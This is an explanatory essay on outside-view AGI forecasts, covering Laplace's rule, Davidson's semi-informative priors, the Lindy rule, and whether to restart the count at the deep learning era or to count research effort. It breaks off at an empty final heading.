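# Treating the deep learning era as a new regime in outside-view AGI forecasts

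## How outside-view forecasts turn years without AGI into a probability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Artificial intelligence researchers have pursued it since the 1950s. One family of forecasts relies almost entirely on that record. The forecaster counts the years of effort that have not produced AGI, then uses a rule from probability theory to turn the count into a chance of success in the years ahead.

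The forecaster must choose a year to start counting from, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2020 could use the oldest rule of this kind, which comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the count starts at the end of 1956, the year of the field's founding conference, it contains 64 years without AGI, and the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. If the count starts at the end of 2012, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) began to take over the field, it contains eight years without AGI, and the chance is 64%. The two calculations differ only in whether the forecaster may discard the first 56 years.

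Five dates come up repeatedly as possible starting points or turning points:

- 1956: A summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire launched artificial intelligence as a field of research, on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence.
- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin and drew much of the field to deep learning.
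- 2017: Researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that processes the words of a passage in parallel and so made much larger language models practical to train.
- 2020: The company OpenAI presented GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion adjustable weights that could take on new tasks from a few written examples.
- 2024: OpenAI released o1, an early "reasoning model", which the company had trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

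### Years as trials

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished two ways of predicting how a project will go. A forecaster taking the inside view lists the remaining steps and estimates how long each will take, while one taking the outside view starts from how comparable projects turned out. For AGI, an inside-view forecaster might estimate how much computation training it would take and when somebody could afford that much. Such estimates are useful, but the forecaster may be wrong about which steps matter.

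Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed a detailed outside-view alternative for the funder Open Philanthropy. (The definition of AGI above is his.) He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who has received only annual updates on the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, and the fact that AGI does not yet exist. He then asks what probability that person should give to AGI by some later year.

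For the person in isolation, each year without AGI makes it somewhat more likely that AGI is hard to build. To measure how much, Davidson treats each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, like one toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias corresponds to the annual hazard, the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before.

The model treats this hazard as constant but unknown. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's work from a research institute that studies AI trends, distinguishes the hazard from the forecaster's estimate of it. Each failed trial lowers the estimate, because a run of failures would be surprising if the hazard were high.

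Davidson concedes that real research is not a series of identical coin tosses. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. In those models the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines, yet after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is because someone with no information about the steps cannot rule out that only one remains. Davidson does not consider this conclusive, since he examined only a few such models.

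### Laplace's rule and its faults

Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for somebody who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He gave equal weight to every value between 0 and 1 of the unknown probability p. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. In the case of AGI, p is the chance that a year's work succeeds, so n failures in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the flat prior by this quantity, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives a density of (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. As n grows, the density piles up near zero. The chance of success on the next trial is its mean:

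∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule for a record with no successes. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the fraction of successes, gives the same probability.

Davidson applies the rule to the 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020. The chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years to the end of 2036 fail is therefore

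65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves 16/81, or 20%, for AGI by 2036. Starting from the end of 2012, the same product runs from 9/10 to 24/25 and collapses to 9/25, hence the 64%.

Davidson presents the 20% but rejects it, because Laplace's rule starts with too high a probability. Before any trial, n is zero and the rule gives 1/2. Somebody leaving the Dartmouth workshop would have had to put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and at 1 − 1/11, or 91%, within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The estimates remain too high as failures accumulate, because the rule treats those failures as the only reason for doubt, and a sensible observer would also have had doubts before the first trial.

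In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson shows the same fault outside AI. The rule would have given even odds of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had nuclear weapons, and even odds in 2003 that the Gherkin, a newly finished London skyscraper, would collapse within a year. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an online essay, argues that the fault lies in the uniform prior, which gives the range from 0 to 0.0001 no more weight than the range from 0.3456 to 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare edge cases and few succeed almost exactly 34.56% of the time.

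Another fault is that the forecast depends on the length chosen for a trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 91% with yearly trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other uses ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, even though they have the same data and don't disagree about earthquakes.

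These faults matter for a restart in 2012 because Laplace's rule gives even odds of AGI in the first year after any new start date. A forecaster who reset the count at the end of 2012 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving during 2013 and a 91% chance of arriving by the end of 2022. Much of the 64% in the opening example is therefore an artifact of the rule. That makes the figure a poor argument either for or against restarting the count, since a better rule might behave differently.

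### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of repeated trials but replaces Laplace's uniform prior with one from the beta distributions, a more flexible family that includes the uniform prior. The forecaster must then choose a first-trial probability, a number of virtual successes, a start time for the regime and what counts as one trial.

The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failure. Written as 1/N, it equals 1/2 under Laplace's rule. Davidson prefers a value between 1/1000 and 1/100 for a calendar year of research, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He reaches that range through four reference classes, which are groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect:

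- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Davidson lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he takes a 25% chance of success within a century as a conservative figure, which corresponds to 1/300.
- Technologies that transformed work and society. If only the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions qualify, and if such events come in proportion to technological progress, the first-trial probability should be below about 1/130.
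- Other transformative technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020. Applying a high probability to all of them would predict far more breakthroughs than anybody expects, which suggests a ceiling of about 1/100.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, of which roughly one in 170 falls in a given year.

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and puts most weight on the ambitious technologies. The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input. With a 1956 start and yearly trials, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036, 1/300 gives 4.2%, and 1/1000 gives 1.5%.

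The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast the estimate falls when trials fail. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without AGI. With one virtual success, the estimate drops to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it drops to 1/600, which Davidson considers far too large a change because the failures were never very surprising. With ten, it drops only to 1/105, as though the forecaster had known from the beginning almost exactly how hard AGI was. Davidson favors values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. The choice has a moderate effect. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4%.

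The regime start-time is the date before which failures are very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Davidson mostly uses 1956, and he finds that other plausible dates change his results little when the first-trial probability is low. In a later post, he proposes a sharper test, which is that the regime should start when the event becomes significantly more probable. Some start dates are clear under this test, since the Gherkin could not collapse before it was built, and two countries could not fight a nuclear war before both had nuclear weapons. AGI has no equally clear start date. Anyone who wants to start in 2012 has to argue that the chance of success rose substantially around then and that the earlier failures belong to a different process.

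A trial, the unit of the count, can be a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power. Under the second definition, a period of rapid growth contains more trials. The first-trial probability has to change with the unit, and this adjustment removes the seismologists' problem. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance in the first twenty years of effort will get practically the same forecast from yearly or monthly trials, provided that the monthly first-trial probability is correspondingly smaller.

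With one virtual success the inputs combine into a short formula. After n failures the next trial fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the one after that with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and the product over m trials cancels as it did for Laplace. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

When N is large, the final 1 makes little difference, so m/(N + n + m) is close enough. In Davidson's example, N is 100, n is 64 and m is 16. The exact formula gives 16/179 and the shortcut gives 16/180; both round to his 8.9%. The shortcut fails only for very small numbers. For Laplace's first year, it gives 1/3 instead of the correct 1/2.

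The formula adds N and n together in its denominator, so a first-trial probability of 1/100 has nearly the same effect as a century of failure before the count begins. The start date therefore matters less when N is large. Moving it from 1956 to 2012 takes 56 years out of the denominator. Under Laplace's rule, the denominator shrinks from 81 to 25 and the forecast more than triples. With N at 100, the denominator shrinks from 179 to 123, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 8.9% to 13%. With N at 300, the chance rises from 4.2% to 5.0%, a change far smaller than the uncertainty about N.

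That comparison holds N fixed, but someone who thinks deep learning began a new regime has reason to change it. If deep learning made AGI easier to reach, the first-trial probability for the new period should be higher than the one for 1956. With an illustrative value of 1/20, counting from 2012 gives a 37% probability of AGI by 2036. Restarting the count can therefore raise a forecast both by discarding old failures and by replacing the original estimate of difficulty. The new estimate has the larger effect here, but it can't be derived from a count of years.

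### The Lindy rule

The Lindy rule is simpler and doesn't require a first-trial probability. Under this rule, something that has lasted t years has an even chance of lasting at least t more. In AGI forecasts, t is the number of years that have passed without AGI.

The rule follows from Laplace's when trials become very short. Cut each year into k trials. The past t years then contain kt failures and the next s years contain ks trials, so Laplace's rule gives ks/(kt + ks + 1) for the chance of a success. As k grows, the 1 becomes negligible and k cancels, which leaves

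s/(t + s)

Sevilla and Erdil recommend this limit for events that have never happened because it gives the same answer whether time is measured in days or decades. The limit equals 1/4 when s is t/3, 1/2 when s is t, and 3/4 when s is 3t, so these values of s are the quartiles.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same result by a different argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He reasoned that an observer with no special place in time is equally likely to come upon a thing at any point in its life, so the fraction of its life already past is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A thing that has lasted t years will end within s more years if that fraction is at least t/(t + s), which has probability s/(t + s). Gott had applied the argument in 1969 to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance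 of lasting at least another two years and eight months but no more than another 24 years, and it came down 20 years later.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that Gott's rule cannot be a universal method. Gott's reasoning starts from a known total duration and ends with a claim about an unknown one. Under probability theory, that step requires a prior over durations, which should include whatever else the forecaster knows. In one of Caves's examples, the rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-two chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In another, an excited atom with a known decay rate has the same prospects after surviving fifteen minutes as a newly excited one.

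The atom example also shows that Laplace's rule depends on uncertainty about the hazard. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) proves that long-lasting things can have longer futures even if their hazard is constant, as long as its size is uncertain. Survival is then evidence that the hazard is probably low, and Laplace's rule works the same way. When the observer already has good information about the hazard, age adds little. Davidson therefore accepts this reasoning when past duration is the main reason to expect something to continue. He finds that plausible for the survival of Christianity but rejects it for a building that has stood for a month.

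The rule's forecast for AGI depends heavily on the start date, which is disputed. Suppose that every year through the end of 2025 counts as a failure. Starting in 1956 gives 69 years without AGI, a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2048 and even odds by 2094. Starting in 2012 gives 13 years without AGI, a one-in-four chance by 2030 and even odds by 2038.

Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version of the rule does particularly badly when there is prior reason to expect success to take a long time and the observation period is short. Both conditions apply to a count from 2012 for anyone who shares Davidson's view of how hard AGI looked at the outset. In Davidson's formula, the Lindy rule is equivalent to setting N to zero. Restoring N to 100 while keeping the 2012 start moves the date of even odds from 2038 to about 2138.

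## The case for restarting the count with deep learning

Davidson's formula counts 1957 and 2019 equally, each as one year of trying that failed. People who want to restart the count deny that the two years are comparable. Their argument, called the relevance argument, is that a failed attempt is evidence that AGI is hard only if the attempt could have succeeded. Researchers who lacked enough computing power, enough data or a workable method of learning from data could not have built AGI, however easy it becomes once those things are in place.

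Suppose a forecaster considers two possibilities: with the prerequisites in place, a year's work has either a 5% chance of producing AGI (the easy case) or a 0.5% chance (the hard case). If the prerequisites were in place from 1957 to 2012, the probability of 56 straight years of failure was about 6% in the easy case and 76% in the hard case, so those failures shift the odds toward the hard case by a factor of 13. If the prerequisites were missing, failure was certain in both cases, so the odds don't change.

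The forecaster doesn't have to be sure that all 56 years were hopeless. At even odds, the record of failure has a probability of 53% in the easy case and 88% in the hard case, and the factor favoring the hard case drops from 13 to 1.7. A long run of failures is weak evidence of difficulty when there is another good explanation for it.

The usual 1956 start already relies on this reasoning. Davidson considers several earlier dates, including 1945, when the first digital computer appeared; 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols; and 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% from a 1956 start, 3.3% from 1650 and 0.22% from 5000 BC. Anyone who prefers 1956 excludes thousands of years of failure, presumably because nobody in those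 years had a computer or a research field, so the dispute is over when to start the count.

One objection is that the line is visible only in hindsight. Open Philanthropy's (2016) review of the field's history found that some of the earliest AI researchers thought human-level machine intelligence might take only a couple of decades. They did not regard their own attempts as hopeless. That is no reason to ignore what people have learned since, but today's researchers may also lack something essential without knowing it, in which case the years since 2012 are as irrelevant as the years before.

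This possibility lowers the forecast. The previous section gave an illustrative 37% chance of AGI by 2036 for someone at the end of 2020 who counts from 2012 with a first-trial probability of 1/20. If the same forecaster had begun with even odds that deep learning could produce AGI, those odds would be somewhat worse than even after eight failed years, and the chance that deep learning delivers AGI by 2036 would be about 15%. The case for a restart therefore needs a reason to believe that current attempts can succeed, as well as a reason to discard old failures.

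Davidson also built a model that allows for missing prerequisites without specifying when they arrive. This conjunctive model resembles his step-by-step models, except that the required achievements are independent and can come in any order. It gives a low chance of success in the early years, which he finds intuitive because he thinks AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957. He then adjusts the inputs so that the chance of success in the first hundred years is the same as in the simple model. With his central first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Early failures count for less in this model, but the effect is modest. To get a larger effect, a forecaster would have to claim to know that particular prerequisites have arrived.

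### Dating the start by computing power

A restart looks suspicious if the forecaster chose the date because progress since then has been impressive. Basing the date on computing power could avoid this problem. Davidson imagines an isolated person who receives annual figures for computing power, and who could therefore work out when there was enough of it without hearing about any AI results.

Davidson bases his main late start-time on the computing power of the human brain. His colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks, with a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic.) Davidson then looks for the first year in which somebody could have bought machines of that speed for $1 billion, which price records suggest was roughly 2000.

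With calendar years as trials, the later date again matters most when the first-trial probability is high:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, counting from 1956 | AGI by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

It is generous to call a brain-scale machine "affordable" in 2000. A government could have bought one, but AI researchers were not working with one. By Davidson's own figures, the largest training run as late as 2020, GPT-3's, cost about $4.6 million, less than half a percent of the billion dollars he allows for 2000.

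His other threshold depends on the computing power that developers actually used. It rests on what he calls the brain debugging hypothesis, that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a human brain and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find the faults and check that it works. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and about 10⁶ seconds in two weeks, the minimum is 10²¹ FLOP. On this hypothesis, a project that used less had no chance of producing AGI, so the count cannot begin until some project uses more.

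GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, around 300 times the threshold. Davidson reports that spending on the largest training runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. With tenfold growth every two years, a 300-fold increase takes about five years, so training runs would have crossed the threshold around 2015. Very few failures have occurred since then. In one of Davidson's forecasts that treats increases in computing power as trials, starting the count late raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 12% to about 17%.

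Both thresholds are uncertain because the estimate for the brain is uncertain. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ is a median, so it implies about an even chance that less would be enough. That is hard to reconcile with a probability of zero below the threshold. A better learning method might also need less computing power than the brain. Davidson says he doesn't literally believe the hypothesis, and he uses it as one anchor among several. In forecasts that count computing power, he gives a late start half the weight. Elsewhere he gives it much less, because he thinks it is plausible mainly for people who already accept that computing power drives AI progress.

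One date comes twelve years before AlexNet, which appeared in 2012, and the other probably a few years after it, although both start from the same estimate of the brain. Computing power therefore supports a late start in general, but it doesn't show that deep learning made the difference. To argue for deep learning in particular, a forecaster has to claim that earlier learning methods could not have worked and that this one can. Figures for research inputs can't settle that, so the forecaster has to look at what deep learning has achieved, and this gives up some of the independence that made the outside view attractive.

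### Two counts in one forecast

In August 2020, shortly after GPT-3 appeared, users of the discussion site LessWrong posted their forecasts in *Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines* (2020). One user, datscilly, used both start dates.

The first count started with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. Under the Lindy rule, 64 years without AGI gave quartiles of 21, 64 and 192 further years, or roughly 2041, 2084 and 2212. The second count applied only if the machine learning methods of the day could be scaled up to AGI. For that case, datscilly suggested a 50% interval from 2028 to 2045, reasoning that the current burst of research had begun in 2012 or 2013. datscilly took both counts into account in the final forecast but didn't state a weight for each.

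The second interval differs from what the Lindy rule gives. With eight years elapsed since 2012, the rule would put the quartiles near 2023, 2028 and 2044. The upper end matches, but datscilly's lower end falls at the rule's median. The answer includes no explanation for the shift, though another participant's reply suggests a good reason for one. The rule always gives the next few years more probability than any later period of the same length, and the participant objected that people had plenty of evidence against AGI arriving within months. Counting from a recent date makes this fault worse because it moves more of the probability into the near future.

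Ethan Perez, also writing in the thread, divided the question similarly but assigned a probability to each part. He gave a 25% chance that developers would reach AGI by scaling and combining existing techniques, most likely between 2024 and 2037. He got the 25% by multiplying the chances of three stages: 3/4 for a language model with human-level ability, 2/3 for adding vision to it, and 1/2 for teaching it to act in the world. He gave the other 75% to futures that required fundamental breakthroughs. He thought the timing of breakthroughs was too unpredictable to estimate, so he spread that probability evenly over the rest of the century and left 15% for after 2100.

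*Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a review by one of the organizers, found the same division in many of the 14 forecasts. Participants who assumed that the current paradigm would suffice typically expected AGI between 2023 and 2033, while those who assumed a paradigm shift expected it between 2035 and 2060. The review proposed that forecasters make this structure explicit by estimating the chances that scaling is enough, that a new paradigm is needed and that something prevents AGI altogether, then giving a separate range of dates for each.

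This is a better use of a recent start date than replacing 1956 with 2012, because the forecaster has to say how likely the new regime is to lead to AGI. It can also lead to counting some scenarios twice. In a comment on the review, the organizer gave 25% weight to Perez's scaling forecast, 60% to datscilly's overall forecast, and the remaining 15% to AGI after 2100 or never. The median moved from 2046 to 2040. Perez wondered whether the blend double counted some scenarios, because datscilly's forecast already included the possibility that existing methods would lead to AGI.

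The 1956 count gives a 25% chance of AGI by about 2041, by any route. Perez's scaling scenario also has a 25% chance, and it ends by 2037. If both figures are right, scaling accounts for the whole 25% and breakthroughs add nothing before 2041. But a forecaster who also applies the 1956 count to the breakthrough scenario gets 25% plus a quarter of the remaining 75%, or 44%. The breakthrough scenario therefore needs a separate forecast that assumes existing methods have failed.

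### The next paradigm and the present trend

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay published in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses how long a breakthrough would take. He addresses people who say that large language models can never become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it must therefore be far away. Alexander grants the first two claims for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion.

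Alexander asks how large the missing discovery would have to be. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but not language models, so on his view the field went wrong around the time of the transformer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Alexander applies the Lindy rule to both cases. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance as large as deep learning is sixteen years. The same rule gives a 25% chance of the first within three years and of the second within about five. Even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore take seriously the possibility that one arrives around 2030.

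Alexander considers two reasons why the wait might be longer. Later discoveries may be harder because researchers make the easy ones first, but he answers that the number of AI researchers has grown very fast. A new paradigm might also take years to produce major results, as the transformer did when five years passed between its invention and ChatGPT. He replies that developers spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have.

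The arithmetic is correct, but the rule is a poor fit for the question. It is designed for an event that has never happened, whereas Alexander's list of landmarks contains several past advances and the gaps between them. The multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, dates from 1967, 43 years before his date for modern deep learning. A forecast of the next advance on the scale of deep learning should give some weight to that gap, which the rule leaves out.

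Alexander's account of how companies behave raises a bigger problem. He expects AI developers to stay with language models as long as scaling works. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from where it stopped. If that is right, the major developers have hardly looked for a successor since 2017, and by the relevance argument those nine years are weak evidence of how long a serious search would take. After a stall, the wait for a successor could be much shorter than nine years, but it could also be much longer because nobody has tested those proposals at scale.

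In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published the same month, Alexander applies the rule to another question, how long the present rate of progress will last. Critics often say that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S-shape, or sigmoid. Alexander agrees but points out that this doesn't help predict when. Forecasters have repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off and the growth of solar power to slow, but both trends continued. He also cites a team from the Wharton business school that fitted curves to the rising capabilities of AI systems in early 2026, but the next model departed from their prediction.

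His default for a poorly understood process is the Lindy rule. Most people date the era of scaling to 2019, so by 2026 it had lasted seven years and the rule gives it a median of seven more. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

Alexander recommends this only for people who reject detailed models of AI progress, and it works well as a reply to somebody who is confident that a plateau is imminent. His examples are weaker evidence about trends in general, because he chose them for plateaus that failed to arrive on schedule. He also includes one trend that did flatten, the airspeed record. Successive generations of aircraft engine raised it to about 3,500 kilometers per hour, where it stayed because nobody had sufficient reason to pay for anything faster. AI developers have much stronger commercial reasons to continue, but the case shows that a successor doesn't always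 follow when a technology reaches its limit.

### Three different waits

These forecasts all count years from some recent date, but they are waiting for different things:

| Event | Count starts | Even odds by the Lindy rule |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 1956 | 2094 |
| AGI arrives | 2012 | 2038 |
| The present trend ends | 2019 | 2033 |
| An advance as large as the transformer | 2017 | 2035 |
| An advance as large as deep learning | 2010 | 2042 |

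All the dates except the first are close together, but they do not show agreement that AGI will arrive in the 2030s. A new paradigm is not itself AGI, and one or two more might be needed after it. The present trend could also end in a stall, with AGI still unsolved.

For the 2012 row, even odds of AGI by 2038 follow only if deep learning cannot stall first. If deep learning began a new regime, that regime could end because researchers build AGI or because the approach stops improving and something else replaces it. Neither has happened in thirteen years, which is evidence about how soon the regime will end, but not about which ending is more likely. If the regime has even odds of ending by 2038 and half of such regimes end in AGI, the chance that deep learning produces AGI by then is 25%. If only one in ten ends in AGI, the chance is 5%. A successor could still produce AGI by 2038, but researchers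 would first have to find it and then need more time to reach AGI with it.

Another year of steady progress without AGI also counts as one more failure to reach it, which moves the expected date back. But the same year means the trend can be expected to go further, which would encourage someone who thinks the trend leads to AGI. The count includes only the failure and ignores how much closer the year brought AGI, if it brought it closer at all.

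## The case for counting effort instead of years

A forecaster can also give recent years more weight without choosing a restart date. Davidson cites a count of 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019, and supposes that about ten people worked in the field in 1956. If each unit of work counts as an attempt, rather than each year, 2019 contained about two thousand times as many attempts as 1956. The forecaster can still start counting at the Dartmouth workshop, because the early years then add too few failures to matter much.

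In the 2020 LessWrong thread, a participant replied to datscilly's forecast with the simplest version of this argument, which they had heard elsewhere. It applies the Lindy rule to researcher-years, where one researcher-year is a year of work by one person, and gives an even chance that the field has already done half the work that AGI requires. The participant thought this suggested much shorter timelines, since most of the researchers had been active only in the previous ten years or so.

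If the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, total researcher-years grow at the same rate in the long run and double every 6.6 years. Applied at the end of 2026, the rule would therefore give even odds of AGI by mid-2033, compared with the 2090s when it is applied to calendar years since 1956.

The participant doubted the argument because the same reasoning would put the field halfway to a rat's brain, a human brain and a vastly superintelligent machine all at once. The argument also has a bad track record. If effort grows at a steady rate, the rule gives even odds of AGI within 6.6 years at every date, including 1956. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have put the probability of 70 years without AGI at about one in 1,500.

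### Why Davidson counts percentage increases

Davidson considered treating each researcher-year as a trial and rejected the idea for similar reasons. In a field that grows exponentially, each year adds a number of trials proportional to the total so far, so repeated failure doesn't lower the estimated chance of success in the next year. If the field grows 11% a year, that chance settles at about 10% a year and would still be 10% after a million years without AGI.

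A forecaster can soften this by assuming from the start that AGI needs a very large number of researcher-years. The early failures then lower the forecast only slightly, but the probability is concentrated in the few decades when the field passes that number. Davidson sees no reason why someone so uncertain about the difficulty should think AGI much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70.

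His own unit is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000. He derives the unit from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers at a given time and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later work. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and when it is negative, new ideas become harder to find. If φ is below 1, dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

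A = k R^(1/(1 − φ))

where R is the total number of researcher-years and k is another constant. A 1% increase in R therefore always raises A by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, the exponent is 2 and A rises by 2.01%.

The condition on φ has good support. If φ were 1, technology would grow at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that the world's effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. Computer chips show the same pattern of returns. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman estimated that each doubling of research labor yields four to five doublings of computing power.

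The model also depends on every 1% increase in A having the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which is much harder to check. Davidson defends this assumption on the grounds that his uncertainty about the necessary progress spans several orders of magnitude. It also seems to him that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each successive 1%. If they did, later increases should count for more than earlier ones, and the forecast would rise.

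### From researchers to a forecast

Davidson chooses the first-trial probability for the new unit so that a field growing at a typical rate gets the same forecast as it would from calendar years. He takes the typical rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. He uses 11% for AI because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew at about that rate over twenty years.

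At 4.3% growth, a year contains about 4.2 trials. At 11%, it contains about 10.5, so each year of AI research counts as roughly 2.5 typical years. The 64 years to the end of 2020 become 159 typical years of failure, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 become 40 typical years of further attempts. With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40/(300 + 159 + 40) = 8%

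compared with 4.2% from calendar years. The increase comes entirely from AI research having grown faster than research in general, and both growth rates are rough. Davidson's sources for AI range from 3% to 21%, which would put the central forecast anywhere between 3.2% and 11%. If he raises the typical rate to 8.6%, the high end for individual fields, the forecast falls from 8% to 5.1%.

Davidson's other effort-based trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute (computing power) that anyone has used to develop an AI system. The model is the same, with compute in place of researcher-years. To set the first-trial probability, he has to decide how many doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings. Researcher-years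 would have doubled about once in that time, so he uses five doublings of compute for each doubling of research.

He then has to forecast compute. He expects its price to fall by two orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2036, and considers spending of either $100 million or $100 billion on the largest training run in 2036. At the lower level, compute would grow by 3.3 orders of magnitude and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7%. At the higher level, compute would grow by 6.3 orders of magnitude and the chance is 13%.

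Davidson also sets the first-trial probability in ways that use biology. In one, there is an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in thirty years, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Others use the computation that took place in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution, which his colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated at 10⁴¹ FLOP. He averages four approaches to get his central estimate for compute:

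| Trial | Low-end | Central | High-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% increase in largest training compute | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The compute row already includes late start-times, because two of the four approaches begin the count only at the brain-based threshold from the previous section. Without any late start, Davidson's central estimate is 12%. Part of the 15% therefore comes from restarting the count, so it is not evidence that a long count can replace a restart.

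### How much of the record is recent

By the end of 2026, deep learning accounts for very different shares of the record depending on the unit:

| Unit | Share belonging to the deep learning period |
|---|---|
| Calendar years since 1956 | 20% since 2012 |
| Researcher-years, growing 11% a year | 77% since 2012 |
| 1% increases in researcher-years | 20% since 2012 |
| Orders of magnitude of training compute | Roughly half since 2010 |

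Fourteen of the 70 years since 1956, or 20%, came after 2012. At 11% annual growth, the total number of researcher-years was about 4.3 times as large at the end of 2026 as at the end of 2012, so 77% of the work took place in those 14 years. But Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total as one trial, and steady exponential growth produces the same number of trials every year, so only 20% of the trials came after 2012. A year of deep learning therefore gets no more weight than a year in the 1960s. His researcher-year forecast is higher than his calendar-year forecast because it counts more trials in every year since 1956, including the years that people who favor a restart want to discard.

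Davidson measures growth in compute from what one dollar could buy in 1956, and his figures imply an increase of almost 18 orders of magnitude from there to GPT-3 in 2020. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that training compute has grown more than fourfold a year in the deep learning era. That rate adds nearly four orders of magnitude by the end of 2026. In Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Tamay Besiroglu, who had helped run Epoch AI, counted nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet. Including growth since the interview, the deep learning era accounts for roughly half of the total of about 21 orders of magnitude. This is more than its share of the years because training compute grew faster after about 2010.

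Even this share depends on an arbitrary starting amount, because a count of percentage increases has to start above zero. Starting with $1,000 of compute in 1956 would remove three of the early orders of magnitude and raise the recent share to nearly 60%. The choice has little effect on the forecast, though. Davidson finds that starting with $100 adds about two percentage points.

### Why the start date still matters

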